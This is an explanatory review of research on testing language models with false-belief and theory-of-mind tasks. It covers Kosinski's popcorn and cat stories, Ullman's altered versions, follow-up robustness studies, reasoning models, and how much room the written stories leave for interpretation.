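# Judging theory of mind in language models: test scores or broader common-sense understanding

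## What is a false-belief test, and how is it given to a language model?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and other mental states to people, and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. People use it when they hide a birthday present, for example. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers have more recently begun to test them for theory of mind, usually with a very short story.

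In one of these stories, Sam finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, and she reads the label. The question is what Sam believes is in the bag. The answer is chocolate, which a reader ordinarily works out by distinguishing what is in the bag from what Sam has reason to think is in it. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that the language model GPT-3.5 also answered "chocolate" and solved nearly all of forty such tasks.

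On one view, psychologists credit young children with theory of mind based only on their answers to stories like Sam's, so a model that passes the same tests under careful controls should get the same credit, unless the tests were never sound. On the other view, a high score is only weak evidence. Working out what people think is part of common sense, so a model that can do it should also be able to handle a reworded story, a follow-up question or a situation in which somebody has to act. A model might do well on forty stories of one type without being able to handle any of these.

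### Why a false belief?

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), two primatologists who asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to themselves and others. They called this ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them helps predict what others will do. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials.

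Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had understood what the actor wanted and knew, but they recognized other explanations, including that she simply chose what she would have done in the actor's place. Three philosophers who commented on the paper, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, raised a similar worry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) recounts. If two animals both know where the food is, one can predict the other's behaviour from its own knowledge, so an experimenter can't tell whether it has attributed any mental state to the other. The experiment needs a case in which the two animals' mental states differ. Beliefs can provide one because they can be false, whereas nobody can know or see what isn't so, and competitors often want the same thing.

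In Dennett's version, a chimpanzee watches an experimenter leave the key to a banana locker in Box A. While the experimenter is away, the chimpanzee sees a second person move the key to Box B. If the chimpanzee expects the experimenter to look in Box A on returning, that expectation can't be a copy of its own knowledge, because it knows the key is in Box B.

This rules out one shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without using the ability being tested, but it doesn't rule out all of them. For example, a chimpanzee that had only learned that people go back to where they left things would also look towards Box A.

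### The two classic stories

Children can answer questions about what they expect, which chimpanzees had no easy way to signal. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children aged three to nine, according to their abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. In the test's story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he returns. Psychologists call this an unexpected-transfer task, a false-belief test in which somebody moves an object while the character is away.

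Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced the best-known version of the false-belief test in 1985, using two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, where she believes the marble still is. A child who answers "the box" has given the marble's real location instead of Sally's belief about it. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is, because a child who didn't follow the move could answer "the basket" without considering what Sally believes.

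The other classic is the unexpected-contents task, which Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer introduced in 1987. In this task, a container holds something other than its label or appearance suggests. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) gives the example of a crayon box that holds Smarties, the sweets that give the task its nickname. The child, who now knows about the sweets, has to work out that somebody who hasn't looked inside will expect crayons. The false belief comes from the packaging, not from anyone moving an object, so the child also has to know that packages normally match their contents. Sam's bag of popcorn is a written version of this task.

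According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children pass such tests at around four to six, and most three-year-olds fail them. Some researchers have claimed that even babies understand false beliefs, based on where the babies look. The findings conflict, and most researchers still think theory of mind develops in the preschool years, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

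As with Dennett's chimpanzee, passing either story alone doesn't prove an understanding of false belief, because a child who always names the object's original location will pass the Sally-Anne task. Experimenters therefore add a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character knows the facts. For example, Sally might stay in the room and watch Anne move the marble. The right answer is then the box, and anyone who always names the original location gets it wrong.

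### Putting the story to a model

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe how researchers came to equate passing the Sally-Anne task with the ability to attribute false beliefs, and that ability with theory of mind as a whole. Researchers could then use the task as a ready-made test for models, and many did. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), most work on theory of mind in machines uses false-belief tests, usually the Sally-Anne and Smarties stories.

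A model gets no dolls and no crayon box. The experimenter supplies the story as text, and what happens next depends on the format.

The most direct format ends the prompt on an unfinished sentence and uses the probability the model assigns to each word that might come next. Kosinski added "She believes that the bag is full of" to Sam's story, and GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" 99% and "popcorn" 0%. He worried that the word "believes" might hint that the belief was false, so he also tried an indirect ending: "She is delighted that she has found this bag. She loves eating". This time the model gave "chocolate" 82% and "popcorn" 14%. These probabilities show how strongly the model favors an answer, which a single written answer doesn't. The format is also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Ullman had to correct one of his results after finding that a stray double space had changed the most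 probable word.

Multiple choice is easier to run on a large scale, but it records only which option the model picked. With four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, and the model can't give a sensible answer that the test's makers didn't think of. *ToMBench* (2024) is a large multiple-choice test that covers false belief and many other social abilities. GPT-4 beat the human participants on the false-belief items, but its best average across abilities was 75.3%, against 86.1% for people. *ToMBench* points to how similar false-belief stories tend to be, and calls for a "general and robust" theory of mind across tasks as the criterion instead.

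In the last format, the model answers in its own words and somebody grades the answer. The drawback is that the grader has to decide what counts as correct, but the answer can include reasons, hedges and refusals to commit, which sometimes matter more than the verdict. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a broad set of tests. GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs but struggled to detect faux pas, remarks that offend because the speaker doesn't know something. Follow-up tests traced that weakness to extreme caution about committing to a conclusion rather than a failure to draw the inference.

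Kosinski wanted to avoid that drawback, so he narrowed the wording of his prompts until one word was enough to grade a response. He preferred "The bag is full of" to "The bag contains" because the second can continue with "some popcorn" or "a lot of popcorn". In the final version of his study, software graded every response whose first word matched the answer key (the answer counted as correct), and he reviewed the irregular ones by hand. Some of those he marked wrong were not obviously wrong. In one story a detective finds a mislabelled container, and a model might predict that she believes it holds "valuable evidence", but only bullets or pills count as correct. Kosinski grants that follow-up prompts would probably have raised the scores somewhat.

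### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski, of Stanford University, posted the first version of his study in February 2023. The classic stories were very likely in the models' training text, so he had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write twenty new unexpected-contents tasks and twenty new unexpected-transfer tasks. Each task had three prompts, one about the facts and two about the character's belief. Each also had a reversed version, for example one in which the bag holds chocolate and the label reads "popcorn". A model solved a task only if it answered all six prompts across the two versions correctly.

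GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, solved 85% of the contents tasks and 100% of the transfer tasks, or 93% overall, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-old children. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, and the small early models solved almost none. Kosinski suggested that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

Kosinski did check for shortcuts. The contents stories mention "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so a model couldn't answer by picking the more frequent word. In one transfer story, John leaves a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box. Kosinski shuffled the words of this story 10,000 times, and GPT-3.5 solved only 11% of the shuffled versions. He also tracked the model's probabilities sentence by sentence through a longer version. When Mark moved the cat in front of John, the probability that John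 would look in the basket fell from 80% to 10%. After John put the cat back, the probability stayed high even when Mark moved the cat again in John's absence. So for this one story, GPT-3.5 was not just naming the place where John had last put the cat.

However, the original and reversed stories are both false-belief stories, so a model that read carefully but assumed the character is always wrong would have scored 100% on the full set. Ullman soon showed that GPT-3.5 failed on altered popcorn stories in which Sam has no reason to be wrong.

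Kosinski's revised study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (PNAS, 2024), fixes this flaw. Every task now has a false-belief story and three true-belief controls. The versions for the cat task are below, alongside two crude rules that show what the controls detect.

| Story | Where the cat is | Where John will look | Rule: "the old place" | Rule: "the real place" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
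| Mark moves the cat while John is away | box | basket | right | wrong |
| John is present when Mark moves it | box | box | wrong | right |
| Mark phones John and tells him | box | box | wrong | right |
| Mark takes the cat out, then puts it back | basket | basket | right | right |

Each of the four stories also has a version with box and basket swapped, which makes eight stories. Each story has two prompts, one about the facts and one about the belief. A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly. The forty tasks have 640 prompts in total. Someone who chose between the two words by tossing a coin would solve one task in 65,536.

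Kosinski tested eleven models. GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models solved no tasks. Both versions of GPT-3.5 that he tested solved 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 84%. It did better on the contents tasks (90%) than on the transfer tasks (60%). Kosinski judged its overall score to be on par with that of six-year-old children.

GPT-3.5, which Kosinski had placed at 90% in a later 2023 revision, dropped to 60% when he corrected the stories on his reviewers' advice, and to 20% when he added the true-belief controls. GPT-4 went from 95% to 75% through both changes. GPT-3.5 had probably been relying on the "always wrong" rule for some stories, but the all-or-nothing scoring also accounts for part of its drop. A task in the revised set has four prompts without controls and sixteen with them. If a model's errors fell at random, a 60%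 success rate on four prompts would shrink to about 13% on sixteen (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13), even with no special weakness on true beliefs. Real errors don't fall at random, since one misread sentence can spoil several answers, but we still can't tell from the 20% alone which kind of story the model got wrong.

The comparison with children is even less exact. The first version matched a score of 43% to five-year-olds, while the later 2023 revision matched the same score to children of three and a half. As a result, one GPT-3 model's rating fell from the level of a seven-year-old to that of a six-year-old, although its score was 70% in both versions. The final version uses a meta-analysis of 178 studies, which is a better basis for comparison. But the models needed sixteen correct answers to earn a point, which is seldom required in studies of children, so the comparison is, if anything, stricter on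 the models.

Kosinski also found that the models' scores on the two types of task were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and he took this as a sign of one underlying ability. I would expect a correlation like this in any case, because scores on almost any two reading tests would rise together in a group that runs from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

 Any general gain in language skill would produce the same pattern.

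GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models now, and a model no longer has to be large to solve the classic stories. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) take it as given that language models solve these tasks. They ask whether the models use machinery for reasoning about other minds, memory of similar stories, or some more general computation. They worked mostly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). The version of GPT-3.5 that solved a fifth of Kosinski's tasks had an estimated 175 billion. Sahin and colleagues did not apply Kosinski's sixteen-prompt rule, so the two results are not directly comparable.

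## Why do small changes to a story make models fail?

In the stories of Kosinski's first study, the character was always mistaken. Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, tested whether GPT-3.5 would still predict a mistaken belief when the character had no reason to hold one. He altered Kosinski's two example stories, about Sam's bag of popcorn and John's cat, in four ways each. Then he measured the probability of the next word in the same way as Kosinski.

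### Ullman's eight altered stories

Most of the changes give the character a way to know the truth. For example, Sam can see through the bag, or Mark phones John before moving the cat. Even young children understand that people learn from what they see and from friends they trust. But GPT-3.5 kept giving the answer that had been right for the original story. The table shows how much probability it put on that answer for two kinds of prompt. The direct prompts use "believes" or "thinks". The indirect prompts are about what Sam "loves eating" and where John or Mark "will look".

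| What Ullman changed | Wrong answer | Direct prompt | Indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes tells her what is in the bag | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are a glass chest and a clear plastic box | chest | 94% | 90% |
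| The cat is on the containers, not in them | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% | 54% |

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. When Sam can't read, she also can't see inside the bag, so she has no reason to believe it holds either food. Even "popcorn" would have been a guess, though "chocolate" is still a mistake. In the glass chest story, John may not have looked yet, but GPT-3.5 also failed Ullman's versions in which he looks carefully around the room, and one in which the cat's tail sticks out of an ordinary box.

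GPT-3.5's failure on the story about Mark is the hardest to excuse, because the story adds no glass or phone call. Mark moves the cat from the basket to the box, both men go out and come back, and the question is where Mark thinks the cat is. He put it in the box himself, yet GPT-3.5 assigned "basket" a probability of 99%. When the question was where Mark would look, it assigned 54% to the basket and 43% to the box.

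Ullman suspected that GPT-3.5's training data contained so many stories like Sally and Anne's that the model had learned a pattern in which people look for things where they aren't. This fits the story about Mark well, but fits less well with Kosinski's sentence-by-sentence test, in which GPT-3.5 no longer predicted that John would look in the basket once he had watched the move. GPT-3.5 seems to have accounted for one way of learning the truth, being in the room, but not for several others.

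A second explanation is that the model follows whichever clue came last. Ullman found that the errors with the bag were especially strong when Sam read the label at the end of the story. In the story about the trusted friend, the friend's advice comes first and the label comes last. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), which sets out a formal account of how one mind models another, attributes this failure to fixing on the most recent or most noticeable clue. A system that reasoned properly would keep track of everything Sam has learned and give the friend more weight than the label. But recency can't explain the cat stories, where GPT-3.5 answered "basket" even though the box is the last container mentioned.

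The model got one of the sixteen prompts right. In the transparent-bag story, it gave "popcorn" a 58% probability as the continuation of "She loves eating". Ullman had to correct this result because a stray double space in the original prompt had put "chocolate" ahead, at 53%. A space has no bearing on what Sam believes, so a result this close to even is weak evidence either way. The results on the direct prompts are clearer, since the model gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 94% on seven of the eight.

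### Do the failures hold up across more stories?

Ullman's eight stories and one model are a small sample, even if a clear failure should count for more than a good average, as he argues. Natalie Shapira and colleagues applied his changes systematically to Kosinski's stories. When the container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time, according to Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025). Guessing between the two foods would have given 50%, so the models were reliably choosing the food named on the label rather than just being confused.

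Results for other models were more mixed. In *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nickel, Schrewe and Flek (2024) wrote seven base stories and altered each in up to ten ways, five of which came from Ullman. Including the unaltered stories, there were 68 versions, each with sixteen questions modeled on Kosinski's. They tested Llama 2, Vicuna, Mixtral and Yi, four open models of the time.

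Transparent containers made little difference to three of these models. Llama 2 answered 73% of the questions correctly with or without them, and Mixtral and Yi lost three or four percentage points. Only Vicuna's score fell sharply, from 67% to 54%. But many of the questions were about the facts of the story, which a model can answer without considering anybody's beliefs. When Nickel and colleagues counted a version as solved only if all sixteen answers were right, no model solved more than three of the 68 versions. Three of the four models solved none of the seven unaltered stories, so they had little ability for the changes to disrupt.

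The largest drop came from a change that Ullman hadn't tried. In one story, Charlie doesn't know that mangoes turn red as they ripen, and he buys an opaque box of green ones, which turn red after a few days. All four models scored 19 to 30 points lower on stories of this kind than on the unaltered ones, and three fell below 50%. Nickel and colleagues point to the number of steps involved. The model has to recognize what Charlie assumes about mangoes, see that he will apply that assumption to his box, and work out what he will expect. Each step is easy, but a model that misses any of them gets the answer wrong.

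### Which step is missing?

If a model fails an altered story because the story requires an extra inference, stating that inference should help the model answer correctly. Pi and colleagues tested this on the transparent-container story with a method they call SCALPEL. Each rewording states one thing that a reader would normally infer. The method borrows from research on how people understand sentences, in which experimenters compare two texts that differ in a single respect.

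In one example story, Anna finds a container of ice cream in the freezer, labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model has to complete "She loves eating" with one of the two foods. If the container is transparent, the answer should be ice cream. Pi and colleagues used fourteen such stories and ran every version twenty times on each model. They set the models to vary their answers between runs to measure how often each one went wrong.

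Pi and colleagues tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 that had solved most of Kosinski's contents tasks, including their true-belief controls. It therefore can't have been answering every task as if the character had a false belief. Yet when the container was transparent, it answered correctly only a fifth of the time.

| What the story adds or changes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
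| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She looks at the container and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Control: she looks and recognizes what the label says | not run | 27% |
| Control: she looks and visualizes what is inside | not run | 56% |

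Explaining the word "transparent" had no effect. Pi and colleagues grant that the models may still have understood the word poorly, but that doesn't seem to be why they failed. Adding that the character looks at the container roughly doubled GPT-4's score, though it stayed below chance. GPT-4 reached 90% only with the added statement that she recognizes what is inside, and it then solved eleven of the fourteen stories on a measure similar to Kosinski's.

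The order of looking and reading changed each model's score by only four points. If GPT-4 had simply been following the last clue, putting the label last should have lowered its score much more. So recency may explain part of what Ullman saw in GPT-3.5, but it explains little here.

Pi and colleagues added the two controls after seeing the first results, and ran them only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn their version of GPT-3.5. The extra sentence might have helped simply by putting more words between the label and the question. But GPT-4 scored only 27% on a version of the same length in which she recognizes what the label says, so distance accounts for only a few points. The sentence might also have helped by drawing attention to her mind in general. They included "visualizes what is inside" to test that, and GPT-4 scored 56%.

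This second control is imperfect because a person who visualizes what is inside a transparent container presumably knows what it is, and the phrase directs the reader to the contents, just as "recognizes what is inside" does. Some of the gain from 40% to 90% may therefore come from merely mentioning the inside of the container. Still, changing only "visualizes" to "recognizes" changes the score by 34 points, so the idea of recognizing must have contributed a good deal.

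The averages also don't show how much the results varied between stories. GPT-4 got one of the fourteen right every time without any help, and was right about one time in seven on the other thirteen. Pi and colleagues report that the sentence about recognizing improved the answers in thirteen of the fourteen stories. They take this as evidence against the idea that any change to the wording would have had the same effect.

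GPT-3.5 gained much less from the same sentence. Its 54% is close to chance, even though the story made it almost explicit that she knows about the ice cream. The model must also have failed at something else, such as using what she found to explain why she is delighted.

### Is recognizing what you see part of theory of mind?

What GPT-4's failure shows depends on what we count as theory of mind. Suppose a model fails because it doesn't know that people can see through clear plastic. That knowledge is an auxiliary demand, something a test item requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. A model could lack it and still be good at working out what people believe. But if the model fails because it can't infer what someone knows from what she sees, then Ullman was right that it failed at theory of mind.

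Pi and colleagues changed their emphasis between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the first version, posted in 2024 under the same title, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues suggested that the failures could come from a lack of general common sense "rather than a failure to represent mental states". In the 2025 version, they dropped this suggestion from the abstract and concluded that models "still fall short of robust human-like ToM". They also described inferences such as "looking at a transparent container implies recognizing its contents" as arguably crucial parts of theory of mind. But they had already noted in 2024 that a robust theory of mind includes inferring mental states from perception, and they ended both versions by warning that failing a test of theory of mind may not mean lacking the ability.

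The later view is more convincing. Spelling out that clear plastic lets light through, a fact about materials, didn't help. The models also had to infer that Anna knows the ice cream is there because she looked at it, which is a conclusion about Anna. Psychologists already count this kind of inference as theory of mind when they test children, and the true-belief control for the Sally-Anne task depends on it. It would be odd to treat the same inference as mere background knowledge when a model gets it wrong.

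But GPT-4 did draw this inference in other stories. Each of Kosinski's transfer tasks required it, and GPT-4 solved most of them. So the failure with transparent containers doesn't show that GPT-4 had no way of getting from seeing to knowing. It shows that GPT-4 did so in some stories and not in others, where most people would see no difference that mattered. (People do relatively poorly on the transparent version too, as Strachan and colleagues found, so the comparison with them is not as lopsided as it sounds.)

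Pi and colleagues also argue that GPT-4 can't have been relying only on surface resemblance to familiar stories. Their repaired stories look no more like the standard task than the ones it failed, so a model that only recognized the format should have kept answering "jam". This is a fair point against the simplest version of Ullman's explanation, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 works out beliefs the way a person does, because the sentence that led it to the right answer states outright what the model is supposed to infer.

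### Do newer models still fail?

GPT-3.5 and the 2023 version of GPT-4 answered straight away. Reasoning models, which came later, write out a chain of thought first. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers that can be checked, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested whether this training also helps with Ullman's changes. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, running Claude both with and without thinking. Ullman's stories had been public for years, so the models' training data might have included them, a problem known as contamination. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote a new story for each of his changes. In one, Jake, who loves shoes, finds a see-through shoe box that is full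 of children's toys and labeled "nike shoes".

They report results for seven of the eight changes, with two questions each. A model earned a full point for a correct answer with sound reasoning, and half a point if it came close or corrected itself. On five of the changes (the see-through box, the character who can't read, the trusted friend, the self-written label and the phone call), Claude with thinking earned all ten points. R1 and Grok 3 mini earned nine each, GPT-5 eight and a half, and Claude without thinking seven. GPT-5 lost a full point on a question with no obvious answer, about which way a driver who can't read will turn at a signpost.

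The models scored zero on the other two changed stories, except that GPT-5 earned half marks on one. In that story, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is out. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude's summary of its reasoning about the chest story described each event correctly, called the story "a classic false belief task", and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

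De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two changes are not trivial, because a reader has to picture the room to realize that Adu would see the flower on walking in. People do this without effort, while a language model would have to derive it from the text in several steps. That may be part of the explanation, but the story with the see-through shoe box also depends on what a person can see, and every reasoning model got at least one of its two questions fully right. The wording may be another reason. The shoe-box story adds "so you can see what is inside", whereas neither flower story mentions seeing. The story with the chest even leaves out Ullman's sentence about John looking around the room.

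If this is right, the newer models need fewer hints than GPT-4 did. Saying that anyone could see inside the container did not help GPT-4, and the story also had to say that Anna recognized the contents. The reasoning models apparently needed only a remark about seeing, but they still failed without one. The comparison is rough because it compares one story about shoes with fourteen about other things.

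De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust, and that their reasoning training has probably made them better at finding the right solution rather than giving them a new way of thinking about minds. One reason is the gap in performance between Claude with and without thinking. Another is an earlier finding that this kind of training makes a model reach good answers more reliably but doesn't let it solve problems the original model couldn't.

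De Haan and colleagues also point to a mistake that Claude made with thinking switched off. In the story, Jake puts toys in a box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When asked "Why?", it changed its answer to toys and explained that Jake had just put them there. They take this as a sign that the model had the ability but didn't use it reliably. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the question apparently served as a hint that the first answer was wrong. Claude's second reply began "You're right to question this!", and with two likely answers, it only had to switch to the other one.

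Evidence from inside the models gives their view some support. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues on two small open models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. From the models' internal activity, the researchers could read off both the facts of a story and what its character believed. When they reworded the prompt, the readings of the facts stayed fairly steady but those of the character's belief shifted, even when the new wording made no difference to the story. This looks more like an unreliable ability than a missing one, at least in models of that size.

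But de Haan and colleagues' own paper includes figures that are hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning makes models more robust. In 2025, Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, the source of these figures, tested somewhat older models on reworded stories of the Sally-Anne type. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, got 39% of the false-belief questions and 81% of the true-belief questions right. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, got 100% and 36%. When o3-mini, a smaller model, went from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 63% to nearly 100% on false-belief questions but fell from 66% to 29% on true-belief questions. More effort didn't have this effect on o1, but even at its highest setting o1 got only half of the true-belief questions right.

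A model that had learned to answer as if a character were mistaken would produce scores like these. That tendency would also explain why Claude treated the story about the chest as a classic false-belief task. Reasoning seems to have improved these models' answers on stories with a mistaken character, partly through a trade-off that made their answers worse on stories without one.

De Haan and colleagues propose testing what the training adds by giving the same stories, many times each, to a reasoning model and to the model it was trained from. If the original model sometimes reaches the right answer too, the training has made an existing ability more reliable. If it never does, the reasoning model has learned something new. They couldn't run this comparison on Claude because its underlying model isn't public, but they note that it is possible for DeepSeek R1.

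## How much room for interpretation do the stories leave?

Every score so far depends on an answer key. A model that answers "chocolate" about the transparent bag is marked wrong because Ullman assumed that Sam would see the popcorn. Most readers would probably agree with him, but the story doesn't state that she sees it. If a sensible reader could understand Sam's actions differently, a wrong answer may only show that the model interpreted the story another way.

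A story's room for interpretation is the range of reasonable readings that lead to different answers. This is easy to confuse with an auxiliary demand, such as needing to know that plastic can be see-through. A reader who knows that could still imagine Sam glancing only at the label, which fills a gap in the story in an unusual way.

### What does a reader have to add?

The transparent-bag story has seven sentences. The first two say that the bag is full of popcorn and contains no chocolate. The third adds that the plastic is transparent, "so you can see what is inside". The "you" presumably means anyone, but Sam hasn't appeared yet. The fourth gives the misleading label. In the last three, Sam finds the bag, we learn that she has never seen it before, and she reads the label. The unfinished sentence about what she believes comes next.

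Finding the bag and reading the label are the only things Sam does. To get from there to "popcorn", a reader has to add that:

1. she looks at the contents as well as the label,
2. she recognizes them as popcorn, and
3. she trusts her eyes over the label.

The first step, noticing the contents, is almost automatic, since it is hard to read a label on a clear bag without seeing what is behind it. The second, recognizing the contents, is easy for popcorn. The third, trusting sight over the label, depends on what the container holds. Someone who finds a clear jar of white crystals labeled "salt" will probably believe the label even if the jar holds sugar, because the two look alike. Popcorn and chocolate look different, so Sam should not believe the label, but a reader needs to know something about food to see that. In the experiments by Pi and colleagues, the addition that helped GPT-4 most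 was that the character recognizes what is inside. This covers the second and third steps at once, because someone who recognizes ice cream can't still believe that it is jam.

Some people do have trouble with the story. In an online discussion in 2024, one commenter admitted thinking "chocolate" too. Another wondered whether a model might take "Sam" and "she" for two different people. A third found the story both too vague and too detailed, and asked why it matters whether Sam has seen the bag before. This commenter rewrote the story so that the bag is sealed, Sam can tell chocolate from popcorn, and she looks at the bag as well as reading the label. GPT-3.5 now answered "popcorn".

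But the word "sealed" bothered another reader, who would assume that an open chocolate bag had been reused for popcorn, but that a sealed one must contain some kind of white chocolate shaped like popcorn. This is one of only a handful of comments, but it points to a real difficulty in writing these tests. The rewrite removed one ambiguity and introduced another, and a longer story gives readers more details to question.

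Ullman thought Sam should conclude that there is popcorn inside, but that it would be enough if she didn't expect chocolate. A Sam who is puzzled by the mismatch would meet that standard, but a test that offers only two foods as choices doesn't let the model answer that she is unsure.

### Why is a written story different from a scene with dolls?

The answer "chocolate" may be tempting partly because somebody chose to include the label in the story. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people expect speakers to be cooperative, which includes being informative and relevant. Listeners therefore look for the reason behind a remark. If a host mentions that the last bus leaves at eleven, for example, guests take it as a hint to leave.

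Hu and colleagues point out that this expectation affects written tests but not acted ones. A child watching the Sally and Anne dolls sees the scene directly and can attend to whatever stands out. A reader gets only what an author chose to mention, so every detail seems at least somewhat relevant. In the transparent-bag story, the label comes up twice, the second time at the end. Ullman concedes that reading the label seems redundant when Sam can see the popcorn. A cooperative reader may therefore wonder why the author included this detail and decide that the label must matter to Sam.

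Hu and colleagues exaggerate the effect with a longer version of the story, which they call a bit contrived. It adds that Sam has no prior knowledge of the contents and that she cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. Anyone watching this happen in real life would take all of that for granted. In a written story, it looks as if the author is ruling out Sam's sources of information one by one until only the label is left. By then, a reader may have forgotten that Sam can still see through the plastic.

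Their other example comes from the altered stories that Natalie Shapira and colleagues used. A hard drive contains only audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label reads "video files". A new engineer finds the drive, and her boss tells her that it contains audio and that she should ignore the label. Then she reads the label. According to the answer key, she believes her boss. But "confusingly" is the author's own comment, and it hints early on that somebody will be confused.

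Relevance can also support the opposite reading. The transparent-bag story mentions the clear plastic too, and even spells out what follows from it. A reader who asks why that sentence is there should conclude that Sam sees the popcorn. So Grice's principle better explains why a reader might hesitate between the two clues than why GPT-3.5 was so sure of "chocolate".

Hu and colleagues suggest that people may be better than models at ignoring such hints when they know they are taking a test. Training chatbots to be helpful may teach them to find meaning in details that have none. Another possible cause is that people rarely write down the obvious. Few texts describe someone looking at popcorn and concluding that it is popcorn, so a model trained on text may treat such a sentence as unlikely. Both explanations are plausible but still conjectures.

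### What do people answer?

Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone with theory of mind. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* tested this assumption with 757 native English speakers recruited online. It used three stories about moved objects: John's cat, a carton of orange juice and some chocolate biscuits. Each story had a standard version and four others, each with one of Ullman's changes, for fifteen versions in total. Each person answered only one version, so about 50 people answered each version and about 150 answered each type (the standard form or one of the changes). The models answered each version fifteen times, in a new chat every time.

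People did well when somebody had told the character about the move, and when the question was about the person who had moved the object. They failed when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the containers rather than in them, often predicting that the character would look where the object used to be. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed these two types in the same way, and also failed when the character had been told about the move. Hu and colleagues note that the models still did significantly worse than people on the altered stories.

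All of the study's stories are about moved objects, and none has a misleading label, so the results don't show how people would answer about Sam's bag. Pi and colleagues cite the study as if it had covered the transparent version of the unexpected-contents task.

Adults may have failed the glass-chest story partly because of a line that Ullman kept from Kosinski's original: "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." Strictly, this is compatible with John seeing the cat as soon as he walks in, since he can know where it is without knowing how it got there. But a reader could easily take it to mean that John still doesn't know where the cat is. The line can't be the whole explanation, though, because it also appears, with the names changed, in the phone-call story, where it fits even less well, and people passed that one.

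Strachan and colleagues noticed that in the stories people passed, the character's belief is settled before the character comes home, while in the ones they failed, the character can find out only after entering the room. The wording of the question, where John will "look for" the cat, may add to the problem, since people don't usually look for something they can already see. A reader could reasonably conclude that John hasn't spotted the cat yet and would therefore start with the chest.

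Some of the wrong answers may also have been plain misreadings. One of the study's reviewers proposed a story in which Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with her friend Beth. Beth thinks about taking the tickets out, but only moves them, to the front pocket, once Anna is back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket. The reviewer counted this as a mistake and guessed that psychologists who had seen too many Sally-Anne stories would make it too if they were skimming. In their published reply, Strachan and colleagues agreed that such stories can trip people up in ways that have nothing to do with theory of mind. They warned against confusing what people "ought to" find trivial with what they actually do. (Beth's story has some interpretive room of its own, because it never states that Anna is watching when Beth moves the tickets.)

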